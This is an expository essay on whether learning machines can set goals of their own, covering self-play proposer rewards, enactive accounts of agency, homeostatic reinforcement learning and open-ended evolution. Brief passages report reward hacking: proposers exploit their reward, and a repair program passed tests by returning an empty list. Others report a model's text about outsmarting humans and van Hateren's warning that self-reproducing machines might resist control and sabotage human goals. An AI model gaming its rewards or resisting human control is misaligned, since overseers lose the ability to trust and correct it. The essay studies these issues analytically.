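For example, suppose an agent is two steps from its goal, where it collects a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of the start is 0.81. If the agent's estimates for the start, the halfway point and the goal are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, its three errors are 0.15, 0.22 and 0.2. Their discounted sum is 0.15 + 0.198 + 0.162 = 0.51, which equals 0.81 − 0.3. Different estimates for the halfway point or the goal would change the separate errors but not the total, because those estimates cancel in the sum. The derivation requires the agent to keep its estimates fixed, or nearly so, while it adds up the errors.

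The formula ranks goals like this:

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-learned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible, and the agent expects nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible, but the agent is hopeful | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The agent therefore picks the half-learned goal and switches to another once its estimate has caught up with its ability. It seeks only errors in which it does better than estimated. If it sought large errors of either sign, it would also pick goals at which it kept doing worse than estimated.

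Gershman sets out five criteria for a good subjective function:

- **Coverage.** The agent should eventually pursue a wide range of goals without cycling among a few.
- **Efficiency.** It should favour goals it can achieve in its present state, and move on promptly afterwards.
- **Compatibility.** Choosing goals should need little machinery beyond what the agent already uses to pursue them.
- **Resistance to self-deception.** An agent that writes its own rewards shouldn't be able to declare every state blissful and stop.
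- **Robustness.** The function shouldn't depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

His function plausibly has the first three properties. It drops mastered goals, avoids hopeless ones, and reuses an error signal that the learner computes anyway. On self-deception, he argues that an agent would gain nothing by making everything rewarding, because it would come to expect those rewards and its errors would fall to zero. It could keep its errors high by learning slowly, but then it would collect less reward. This loss discourages slow learning most clearly in a version of his function that gives some weight to value itself. He states the fifth property with less argument.

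A harder problem is that the agent doesn't know $V$. It has only its best guess, $\hat V$, and if it used that guess to predict its own surprise, the prediction would always be zero. It needs some other source for the prediction, such as a record of which kinds of goal have lately gone better than expected. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate where positive errors will come from, and he admits that the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. He leaves open which settings would work well and whether the method could work with a vast number of possible goals.

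His evidence comes mainly from people. He describes an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which young children had to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took a pencil within easy reach when simply told to get one, but when told to play a game to get one, they preferred the pencils they had to jump for. They had set themselves a pointless goal and then pursued it sensibly. This fits a preference for goals with something left to learn, but it also fits any theory in which children like a challenge.

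In Gershman's account, the designer no longer chooses the goals but still sets the rule that ranks them and the form they can take. In the version he works out, a goal is a single state of the environment. He says extending this to other kinds of reward would be straightforward, but the designer would still have to define the range of possible rewards.

### Exercises that a language model writes for itself

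In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that sets its own tasks and tested it on standard problems. One language model writes short programming exercises as the proposer and tries to complete them as the solver. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. The model may have to work out what the program returns for 5 (deduction), find an input for which it returns 11 (abduction), or reconstruct the program from examples such as 1 giving 3 and 2 giving 5 (induction). For the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input. The programming language Python then runs the program twice to obtain the output, and the exercise is rejected if the results differ. Python also checks the solver's answers, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The only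 example the researchers provided at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in several attempts, a fraction written $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say this favours exercises of moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds rarely but at least once. Both descriptions are correct when chance is taken into account. If the solver has a 1 percent chance of solving an exercise, it will usually fail every attempt, and the proposer will get no reward. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$.

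| Solver's true success rate | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The peak is at about 26 percent, which is hard but manageable.

Training on self-written exercises raised a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model in the study, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the system had never practised directly. But on another model, Llama 3.1, self-written exercises added only 3.2 points, while a method that used curated problems added 4.5.

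Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this gain came from the model's choice of exercises by removing parts of the system, using the general 7-billion-weight model. Its score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method. It still reached 45.4 when they trained only the solver and the proposer wrote exercises without any reward, so learning what to propose accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points. Restricting the model to deduction exercises lowered its score by 3.5 points, so the researchers' choice of three exercise types mattered more than the proposer's training. They acknowledge that this training may not be the most critical factor for now.

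"Zero data" also needs a qualification, because the model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code before the experiment began, and the rules of Python define what counts as correct. Zhao and colleagues also call for continued oversight of the process. The Llama version once generated text about aiming to "outsmart" machines and "less intelligent humans". That passage is poor evidence of a real aim, but it didn't come from any exercise that a person had set.

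The proposer's reward measures difficulty rather than learning, which creates a weakness similar to the problem with television static. Suppose the proposer writes a deterministic program that does a long, scrambled calculation and returns a whole number from 1 to 4. The program passes every check, but the solver can't follow the calculation, so it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The proposer then earns almost the highest average reward possible for an exercise from which the solver learns nothing.

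Later systems have varied this method. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards its question-writer when the solver is uncertain and penalises repetition, and Agent0 adds a reward for questions that make the solver use tools. Agent0 takes the solver's most frequent answer as correct. This removes the need for a checker, but if six out of ten attempts contain the same mistake, the system trains on it. SPICE guards against that error by drawing its questions and reference answers from documents, but *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves it dependent on texts that people wrote.

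Such systems have proved hard to sustain. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to question-writers that have learned to exploit their reward. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study that concluded that self-play lasts only if something controls which examples enter the training data and something ties the reward to reality, and that if either fails, training normally collapses. Board games avoid much of this trouble because their rules determine who has won.

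Outside mathematics and code, the proposer has even less information to guide its choice of tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that without a checker nobody can tell how difficult a task is for the solver, and that proposers drift towards tidy, familiar tasks and neglect things like subtle metaphors. A model that sets its own exercises may therefore practise on a narrower range of tasks than a person would have given it.

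### Whose goals are they?

A sceptic can point out that a person wrote the line defining the objective in each of these projects, whether that objective is $F(h)$, the fall in prediction error, $V - \hat V$, or $1 - \bar r$. On this view, the designers have only replaced a specific objective with a more general one, and an agent that looks for learnable goals is following an instruction to do so.

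That is true of the general rule, but it doesn't follow that the designer set the particular goals. If two copies of Gershman's agent were put in separate workshops, one full of rope and the other full of ladders, then after a month one could be practising knots and the other balance. The formula is the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. To predict what either agent will try next, an observer would need to know what it has done and how well it expects to do. The particular goals are the agent's own, just as a daughter's interest in beetles is her own even if her father influenced her deeply by raising her to be curious.

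The reply works best when the agent uses the goal. The robots of 1994 never received their own scores, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, acts differently when the goal changes, and can check for itself whether it has succeeded. The reply works less well when the agent can choose from only a few kinds of goals. Absolute Zero can write a great variety of programs, but it can't choose to learn letter writing instead.

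If setting its own goals required a system to choose the rule by which it chooses them, as a sceptic might insist, nothing could set its own goals. To choose a rule, an agent must already prefer some rules to others, and it can't have chosen all of those preferences in the same way. People didn't choose to find novelty interesting either. Whether it matters that their preferences came from evolution rather than an engineer is a separate question.

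A more reasonable demand, which came up with Krcah's jumping creatures, is that failure should be able to change the rule without a person stepping in. A proposer that keeps setting puzzles the solver can only guess doesn't meet this demand, because its reward stays high. A person who has spent a month on a slot machine may see what is wrong without help, because she also wants sleep, money and the company of friends, and gambling leaves her with less of all three. An agent with a single top-level formula has nothing to compare it with. Combining several intrinsic rewards, as Belikov suggests, would give an agent some competing considerations, although in his proposal the designer still sets the weights.

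## Must a system have something at stake for its goals to be its own?

Some philosophers, biologists and roboticists think that all of a system's own standards start from needs like hunger. A gambler who leaves the slot machine to eat is responding to a need that nobody wrote down for her, since her body would break down without food under any formula. According to the enactive account of normativity, as this view is called, things can go well or badly for an organism because it has to work to stay in existence. A robot that could sit in a cupboard for ten years and come out unchanged has no such need, so on this view nothing can go well or badly for it, however many goals it generates. Rafiee and Sutton relied on this account when they asked whether an agent's standards come from the agent or from outside.

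### The torpedo and the cell

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, partly as a criticism of cybernetics. Cyberneticists explained purpose as feedback. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, compares its course with the target's position and corrects the difference. Jonas agreed that the torpedo senses and steers, but doubted that it was the kind of unified thing that could have a purpose. "A feedback mechanism may be going, or may be at rest", he wrote. The machine exists in either state, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps going.

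A cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting apart. If either fails for long, so does the other, and the cell disintegrates. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps remaking its own components and so keeps itself separate from its surroundings.

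Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, apply these ideas to robots. They object to adding inputs to a robot's controller and labelling them motivations. Domenico Parisi, for instance, described a robot with one input for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke consider the claim that the robot wants to drink a metaphor at best, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning.

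Autopoiesis alone sets a crude standard. A well-fed bacterium and a starving one meet it equally, since both are alive, and once an event has killed a bacterium, there is no bacterium left for it to be bad for. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity as a second requirement. Any living system can survive only a limited range of conditions. An adaptive one can detect, at least sometimes, that it is drifting towards the edge of that range, and can act to turn back. By this standard, a hungry bacterium that swims towards sugar is doing better than one that swims away, although both are alive.

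On the enactive account, whether a system has standards of its own depends on how it is organised now, whereas on theories based on selection history it depends on where the system came from. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and assembled a copy of a person. The copy would have no selection history, but it would starve without food, so on the enactive account it would have standards of its own from the first moment.

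### The argument in steps

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency in "Defining Agency" (2009):

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- **Asymmetry.** It is at least sometimes the source of its interactions and doesn't merely undergo them.
- **Normativity.** It regulates those interactions by a standard of its own, so they can succeed or fail.

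A hand tremor starts inside a person, but it isn't an action, because there is nothing it is supposed to achieve. With these conditions, the enactive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has goals of its own only if it is an individual whose actions can succeed or fail by its own standard.
2. A standard that someone assigns from outside isn't the system's own, since another person could assign a different one without changing the system.
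3. A self-maintaining system exists only while its processes keep one another going, so some conditions lead to its end whether or not anybody calls them bad.
4. If the system detects those conditions and acts to avoid them, it regulates itself by a standard that its own organisation sets.
5. Nothing else supplies a standard that passes the test in step 2.
6. So only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own.

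Paul Bourgine and John Stewart denied that a cognitive system has to produce itself. They imagined a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off, and they counted it as cognitive if it used its sensations to guide its actions so that it met these two conditions. Froese and Ziemke replied by adding an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it left that half, even though leaving makes no difference to the robot.

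That is a good reply when the rule exists only in the experimenter's notebook, but it is weaker when the robot uses the rule. If the robot watches for the line, turns back when it gets close and learns from its mistakes, nobody can change the rule without changing the robot. Step 2 therefore works less well for a standard that the system uses to guide itself than for one it never receives.

### Errors that the system can detect

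Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, reached a similar position by thinking about mistakes. If a frog snaps at a pellet, theories based on selection history can classify its internal state as an error. But to identify the error this way, someone has to know what the state was selected for and compare that with what is there, and the frog can do neither. Bickhard thinks a theory of representation must also explain how a system could discover its own errors, since it couldn't learn from them otherwise.

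His answer, in "The Interactivist Model" (2009), is that representation begins with expectations about action. In a given state, a system expects a certain action to lead to a certain result. If it acts and gets a different result, the expectation was false, and the system can register this without having to compare its state with the world from the outside. The imaginary robot with dust on its light sensor could detect its mistake this way. If it expects no current from a solar panel in its "dark" state, and current flows, it has evidence that something is wrong.

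Reinforcement learners already do something like this whenever they compare an outcome with their estimate, even though they have no metabolism. For Bickhard, though, a result counts as a failure because of how it affects the system's self-maintenance, not merely because it differs from an estimate. A candle flame maintains itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but it can't do anything different when the wax runs low. A bacterium can switch between ways of maintaining itself. It swims straight while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls.

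Bickhard's account has two parts, error detection and self-maintenance, and a machine could have the first without the second. It could detect and correct its errors even if they did it no harm. Bickhard therefore still needs the claim about self-maintenance to show that a system that can detect its errors has goals of its own.

### A reward for returning to balance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected bodily needs with reinforcement learning in "Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability" (2014). Homeostasis is the regulation by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near steady levels, known as set points. If $h_i$ is the present level of quantity $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the simplest version of their theory measures need as ordinary distance and defines reward as the fall in that distance:

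$$D(H) = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal has set points of 100 for energy and 50 for water. It starts at (94, 42), so it is 6 short of energy and 8 short of water, and its distance from the set points is $\sqrt{36+64} = 10$. A juicy fruit moves it to (97, 46), where the distance is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The reward is the reduction in distance, which is 5. The same fruit would move a fully satisfied animal from (100, 50) to (103, 54), for a reward of −5. The value of food already depends on the state of the body, so no separate rule for appetite is necessary.

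One might worry that such an agent would starve itself for the pleasure of relief. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

where $D_t$ is the distance at step $t$. The starting distance $D_0$ is already fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its later distances small. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that lets its distance rise from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0 collects $-10 + 0.9 \times 10 = -1$. This equivalence between collecting reward and staying near the set points is the central result of Keramati and Gutkin's paper. They use it to explain why rats that have learned to expect an injection of alcohol, which cools the body, start warming themselves beforehand.

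Evolution and development determined a rat's set points, while an engineer chooses a robot's. Suppose she changes the energy set point from 100 to 80. The move from (94, 42) to (97, 46) now increases the distance to the set point from about 16.1 to 17.5, so the reward of 5 becomes a penalty of about 1.3. The engineer can therefore make the same meal penalized instead of rewarded by editing one number, without changing anything else about the robot.

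An animal's set points are less arbitrary because its body has limits that don't move with them. A fever raises the temperature the body defends, but not the temperature at which its proteins are damaged. Hamidi and Deacon make a related point about the distance formula. They regard a drive more as a minimum the animal has to meet than as an amount to maximise, because bodily quantities have lethal limits. If the animal dies when its water falls below 40, the formula gives the fatal state (100, 39) a distance of 11 and the survivable state (85, 50) a larger distance of 15. A designer can correct this with different weights or a heavy penalty for dying, but has to know the limits, which the formula doesn't contain.

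An earlier experiment of Di Paolo's shows how well a robot can adapt to limits that a person made up. According to Froese and Ziemke, he evolved simulated robots to approach lights and also to keep each artificial neuron's firing rate within a set range. If a neuron left its range, its incoming connections changed. He then swapped the left and right light sensors, which the robots had never experienced. At first this drove them away from the light and pushed their neurons out of range, but the resulting changes in their connections led some of them to approach the light again. However, Di Paolo had chosen the firing range himself, and its link with light-seeking was largely arbitrary. A robot's neurons could also return to their range without the robot ever finding the light again.

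### An internal estimate of fitness

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, looks for the source of meaning in reproduction. He defines fitness as an organism's expected rate of reproduction at a given moment, which falls in a famine and recovers when food returns. He proposes that organisms contain a rough estimate of their own fitness, spread throughout their physiology, and that this estimate controls how much they vary:

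$$\text{variance of random change} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

In the simplest form, the variance is inversely proportional to the estimate $f_{\text{est}}$, so if the estimate drops from 2 to 0.5, the variance quadruples. An organism that is doing well has little reason to change, but for one in trouble, staying the same probably means extinction. Most random changes make things worse, which lowers the estimate and causes still more change. If a change improves things, the estimate rises and variation decreases, so the organism stays close to the improvement. Van Hateren tested the mechanism in evolutionary simulations and found that it worked, both for change across generations and for learning within a lifetime. It can work because the few successes multiply exponentially and make up for the many failures.

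In his view, the estimate is about the organism's true fitness because lineages whose estimates were unrelated to it would have died out. The parts of the estimate get their reference from the whole. For example, an animal might combine several cues into an internal symbol for danger, which is about whatever in the world really lowers its fitness. The symbol can be wrong because some of the cues may be irrelevant. If animals benefit from warning one another, communication makes their symbols more alike.

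Robots that an experimenter breeds for speed have no such estimate, so van Hateren considers their symbols parasitic on human ones. An engineer could let a robot's estimate of its own speed control its mutations, but somebody must then arrange for fast robots to multiply. If the robots reproduce without help, selection will favour whatever helps them reproduce, and the estimate will gradually track fitness instead of speed, unless the engineer can shield it from change.

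Van Hateren gives a good reason why his mechanism needs exponential growth to be useful, but it is less clear why *meaning* should need it. If training preserved a state in a robot because that state tracked speed, a selection-history theory would already allow that the state was about speed, whether or not the state also controlled the robot's mutations. Van Hateren's account also differs from Jonas's about what is at stake. A salmon that dies after spawning has failed to maintain itself, but may have done very well by van Hateren's standard.

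### The regress of rewards

Hamidi and Deacon connect these ideas by asking where each standard came from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given. In homeostatic theories, it is derived from set points, which came from evolution. They argue that intrinsic rewards such as curiosity also come from outside the system, because an engineer chose those objectives.

Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution can fully explain where organisms' goals come from. Natural selection has no aims, so organisms can't borrow their goals from it. It also works only on things that already persist and reproduce, so it can't explain how such things first arose. Hamidi and Deacon therefore look for an answer in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Its second law implies that an isolated system tends towards equilibrium, a state in which nothing further happens. Living things stay out of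 equilibrium by using energy from outside.

So does a candle flame, for a while, but Hamidi and Deacon call it self-eliminating because it uses up the very conditions that sustain it. They want a system whose activity preserves the conditions for that activity. Their minimal example is the autogen, a theoretical model that combines two chemical processes:

1. In reciprocal catalysis, molecules speed up one another's production. Left alone, the reaction spreads out and exhausts its raw materials.
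2. In self-assembly, molecules lock together into a container, much as a virus's shell does. Left alone, this stops when the loose molecules run out.
3. The catalysis also produces the molecules that form the container, so containers tend to form where the catalysts are.
4. The container keeps the catalysts together and stops the reaction from running away.
5. If damage breaks the container, the catalysts can make more of each other and of the container, and a new one forms.

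Each process supplies a limit that the other needs. This relation between them, rather than any particular molecule, lasts through damage and repair. If the pieces of a broken autogen close up separately, repair becomes reproduction. Hamidi and Deacon think that specialised molecules such as DNA could later have taken over carrying the pattern, in which case a system able to use genetic information would have existed before the information did. They count the autogen as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at persisting, and nobody set that standard for it.

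The autogen is a doubtful case by Di Paolo's requirements. As Hamidi and Deacon describe it, the autogen repairs damage after it happens, and nothing in the description lets it detect that it is approaching failure and change what it does. It would then have only the all-or-nothing standard of bare autopoiesis.

They acknowledge that they haven't shown how an autogenic process could start a Darwinian process in a brain, and that they offer only a template for which biologists would still have to find examples. They also say they haven't dealt with the move to many-celled bodies or nervous systems. They insist that any explanation of human agency must include minimal agency, but say that minimal agency isn't enough to explain it.

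The regress doesn't establish that last claim, because it traces causes, and a goal can have outside causes and still belong to the system that has it. The autogen also has outside causes, two chemical processes that have no goals. If standards can arise from processes that have none, then what matters is the resulting organisation, and it remains to be shown that this organisation must be self-producing.

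### Does a designed metabolism count?

Floreano and Mondada's robot seems to have had something at stake, because it had to recharge its simulated battery or the trial ended. An enactivist would answer that ending the trial did not endanger the robot itself.

Running on real energy doesn't settle whether a robot has something at stake either. Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest unrefined organic matter. Froese and Ziemke consider it slightly more precarious than a robot that plugs in, since the microbes can die. But the robot's own parts would survive, and Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that it is a partnership between microbes and a machine rather than a machine with a metabolism.

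| System | Does it fall apart if it stops working? | Does it change course as a limit approaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Target-seeking torpedo | No | No, it only corrects its aim |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Floreano and Mondada's battery robot | No | Yes, it turns back to recharge |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

Being designed doesn't disqualify a system from having goals of its own. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, after choosing which genes to leave out. It has to feed and repair itself like any other bacterium, so starvation seems as bad for it as for a natural one. Froese and Ziemke set a stricter requirement, that the designer create only the conditions in which an agent can form itself and have no direct influence on the agent. Their argument doesn't seem to require this, because a self-maintaining system's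 limits don't depend on who built it.

Simulations are a harder case, and Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could also be one. A simulated cell "dies" when its energy variable reaches zero because a programmer wrote that rule. By contrast, Randall Beer has used gliders in the Game of Life as a simple model of autopoiesis, because each configuration of cells produces the next and a collision can destroy the pattern without any rule about gliders. Someone who holds that only matter and energy can be at stake, as Hamidi and Deacon do when they require an embodied agent, will still reject the glider. Anyone who thinks organisation is what counts needs a better reason to reject a more complex pattern that could also regulate itself.

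The contrast with living things isn't perfectly sharp either. A dried tardigrade, a microscopic animal that can survive for years without water, shows no detectable metabolism and revives when wet. Jonas's description of an organism as something that has to keep going in order to exist doesn't fit it well. Enactivists could reply that the animal has standards only while active, and that an active tardigrade, unlike a robot, will disintegrate if it stops repairing itself.

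### Goals that do nothing for survival

People play chess, take vows of celibacy and go on hunger strike. A hunger striker's goal is as much her own as any goal could be, even though pursuing it may kill her. If all standards came directly from self-maintenance, her strike would be a malfunction.

Enactivists have two main answers. One is that standards begin with survival but can go beyond it, because creatures that had to stay alive developed nervous systems and societies, which made other goals possible. This may well be how human goals arose, but it doesn't show that a system with a different history must also start with survival. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) defend a view of this kind, but they list the step from agency to cognition and the relation between agency and evolution among its open challenges.

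The other answer is that things other than bodies also maintain themselves. A habit of running every morning makes the next run more likely, and disappears if the runner neglects it for long enough. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a proposal to give artificial agents this kind of autonomy, with stable patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves and so provide a basis for values and norms. The hunger striker could then be maintaining a way of life or a political commitment at the expense of her body.

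This version of the view fits human goals much better, but it weakens the requirement considerably. A machine would need something it can lose, but not a metabolism, and software might be able to supply that. For example, a robot's controller could contain habits that strengthen with use and fade with disuse, even if the robot's body never wore out.

### From being able to perish to having goals

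Even for a bacterium, the argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Some conditions would destroy the bacterium, but it is a further claim that those conditions are *bad for* it. Rocks erode and hurricanes die out over land, and nobody thinks they have failed. The second law can't close the gap, because it describes only what happens to things, not what should happen.

Adaptivity narrows the gap, since the bacterium responds to danger and the rock doesn't. But a thermostat also responds when a room drifts from a target temperature. If that response isn't enough to give the thermostat a goal, the enactivist has to explain why the bacterium's response is enough. The enactivist's explanation is that the bacterium's response helps to produce the bacterium itself. This is a real difference in organisation, but the explanation assumes that it determines whether a system has a goal, which is what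 the argument was meant to prove.

Froese and Ziemke describe self-production and adaptivity as necessary, but don't claim they are sufficient, for having a meaningful perspective on the world. They concede in a footnote that their conclusion doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it makes sense of other things. By that test, the account has much in its favour, because it explains why a system can have a standard that nobody wrote down, and why food matters to a hungry animal in a way that a score need not matter to the program that earns it. This supports the claim that self-maintenance is one source of standards more strongly than the claim that it is the only source.

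### Should anyone build machines with a stake in their own survival?

Engineers have an obvious reason not to build self-producing machines. As Froese and Ziemke point out, nobody wants a robot that falls apart when its battery runs down. But Froese and Ziemke also expect practical benefits. An ordinary control system protects a few quantities but can't protect itself. A self-producing machine would also maintain its own protective mechanism, and might cope with damage its designers had never considered.

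In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose making robots from soft, vulnerable materials, with sensors that register threats to the robot's own condition. They hope such robots would behave more flexibly and might eventually have something like feelings, including empathy. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls in "Artificial Suffering" (2021) for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because very large numbers of conscious machines might suffer.

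Van Hateren ends his proposal with "compelling reasons not to implement" it. Machines that reproduced without help and were guided by their own fitness would sometimes multiply out of control. They would compete with living things for resources, and there would be no reason to expect their goals to agree with ours. He acknowledges that farmers have long controlled animals that reproduce on their own. But he thinks that controlling machines intelligent enough to reason in symbols would presumably be unethical, and that the machines would resist and might sabotage the goals people had set for them.

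## Can a learning machine with designer-chosen criteria be open-ended?

Van Hateren feared machines that nobody could stop from evolving, but most systems people have built stop producing anything interesting even when nobody intervenes. For example, once GenProg had made the sorting program return an empty list, the program passed every test, and no further change could raise its score. Living things, by contrast, have kept producing new forms for billions of years, and people keep producing new tools and theories. Researchers call this capacity open-endedness, but they disagree about how to define it and whether a machine can have it when a person has decided in advance what counts as success.

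### Surprises for an observer, or new kinds of thing

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another. An artifact can be a design, a program or a way of playing a game. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a model that predicts later ones, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that model is about artifact $T$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

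- **Novelty.** For every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. If the observer stops learning, bigger surprises always lie ahead.
- **Learnability.** Whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

Suppose a broken television shows one of four pictures at random, each equally often. An observer who starts by giving the first picture a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has an average loss of about 2.6 bits. With experience, the observer's probabilities each approach 0.25 and the loss approaches 2 bits, so the noise is learnable. It isn't novel, because next year's pictures are no harder to predict than the next minute's. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but experience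 with the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

Tim Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, sorts novelties by how far people must revise their description of a system to accommodate them:

- **Exploratory** novelties fit the existing description, like a change in the number of vertebrae.
- **Expansive** novelties add something new under an existing concept, like a new species of a known genus.
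- **Transformational** novelties require a new concept, like winged flight or vision.

For each kind, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing adaptive novelties of that kind. A system can meet one definition and fail another. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised and beat strong players, who could improve by studying them. In Taylor's terms, AlphaGo is exploratory at most, since every strategy consists of legal moves on the same board. Conversely, Taylor cites the circuit that became a radio as among the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems, but it was a single surprise, and the observer-based definition requires a sequence of them.

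Taken literally, that definition also excludes any deterministic system with finitely many possible outputs. If an observer's frozen model makes the same prediction about every future artifact, $N$ possible artifacts can produce at most $N$ different losses. Once the largest loss has occurred, no later artifact can be less predictable. Hughes and colleagues therefore need their weaker version, in which a system is open-ended up to some time horizon. Taylor makes a similar allowance, because a finite space can be so large that evolution couldn't visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe.

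*TerraLingua* (2026), a project in which language-model agents live together without a preset objective, points out that researchers usually have to choose what to measure in advance, although an open-ended system produces novelty they can't fully anticipate. This difficulty affects the project itself and nearly all such definitions of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues have good reason to fix the loss beforehand, because an observer who could choose it afterwards might find open-endedness anywhere. But an observer who had decided to track only the frequency of Layzell's circuits would not have noticed that one of them had become a radio.

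### Programs that survive by copying themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray used no fitness function in Tierra, the system he described in "An Approach to the Synthesis of Life" (1991). Tierra's programs share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns on its processor. They reproduce by copying themselves into free memory. When memory fills up, a procedure called the reaper removes programs, mostly the oldest. Random errors occasionally change an instruction. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, and let it multiply.

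Shorter programs finish copying sooner, so selection favoured them. Some programs of 45 instructions lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites did well only while hosts were common. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processor time, all without Ray having specified any of these developments.

Taylor's notation shows how a fixed rule can produce such changes. He writes evaluation as

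$$(l, s_r, p_m) = E_L(p, c_a, c_b)$$

where $p$ is an organism's form and behaviour, $c_a$ its non-living surroundings and $c_b$ the other organisms. The result is its lifetime $l$, its schedule of reproduction $s_r$ and its possible mates $p_m$, while $L$ stands for the fixed laws of the system. The function can stay the same while the result for an identical organism changes, because $c_b$ has changed. A parasite that leaves many copies among hosts leaves none without them.

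Ray had still designed much of Tierra, including the instruction set, the reaper, the error rate and the ancestor. He also prevented programs from overwriting one another. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* calls this protection critical to Tierra's success, because programs in the earlier game Core War could destroy each other freely. But the protection also kept Tierra's programs relatively isolated, which limited how they could interact. The processor that interprets their instructions can't evolve.

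Avida, a related system, adds explicit rewards. In "The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logical functions. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50, so the simpler functions had served as steps towards it. A program that performs all nine has no more functions to gain from the list, although it can still improve by copying itself faster.

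*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* lists five conditions that it claims are together sufficient for open-ended evolution:

1. individuals robust enough to reproduce
2. a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions
3. parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves
4. mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another
5. something that keeps driving evolution onwards

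Tierra meets the first condition through memory protection, and its parasites provide at least some of the drive. Its weak point is the medium. Taylor calls the non-living environment "very impoverished", as programs have little to exploit except memory, processor time and other programs. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* reports that most such evolutionary systems fairly soon reach a nearly stable state with no qualitatively new innovations. This claim is an experienced researcher's judgement about the field, not a measurement of when Tierra or Avida levelled off.

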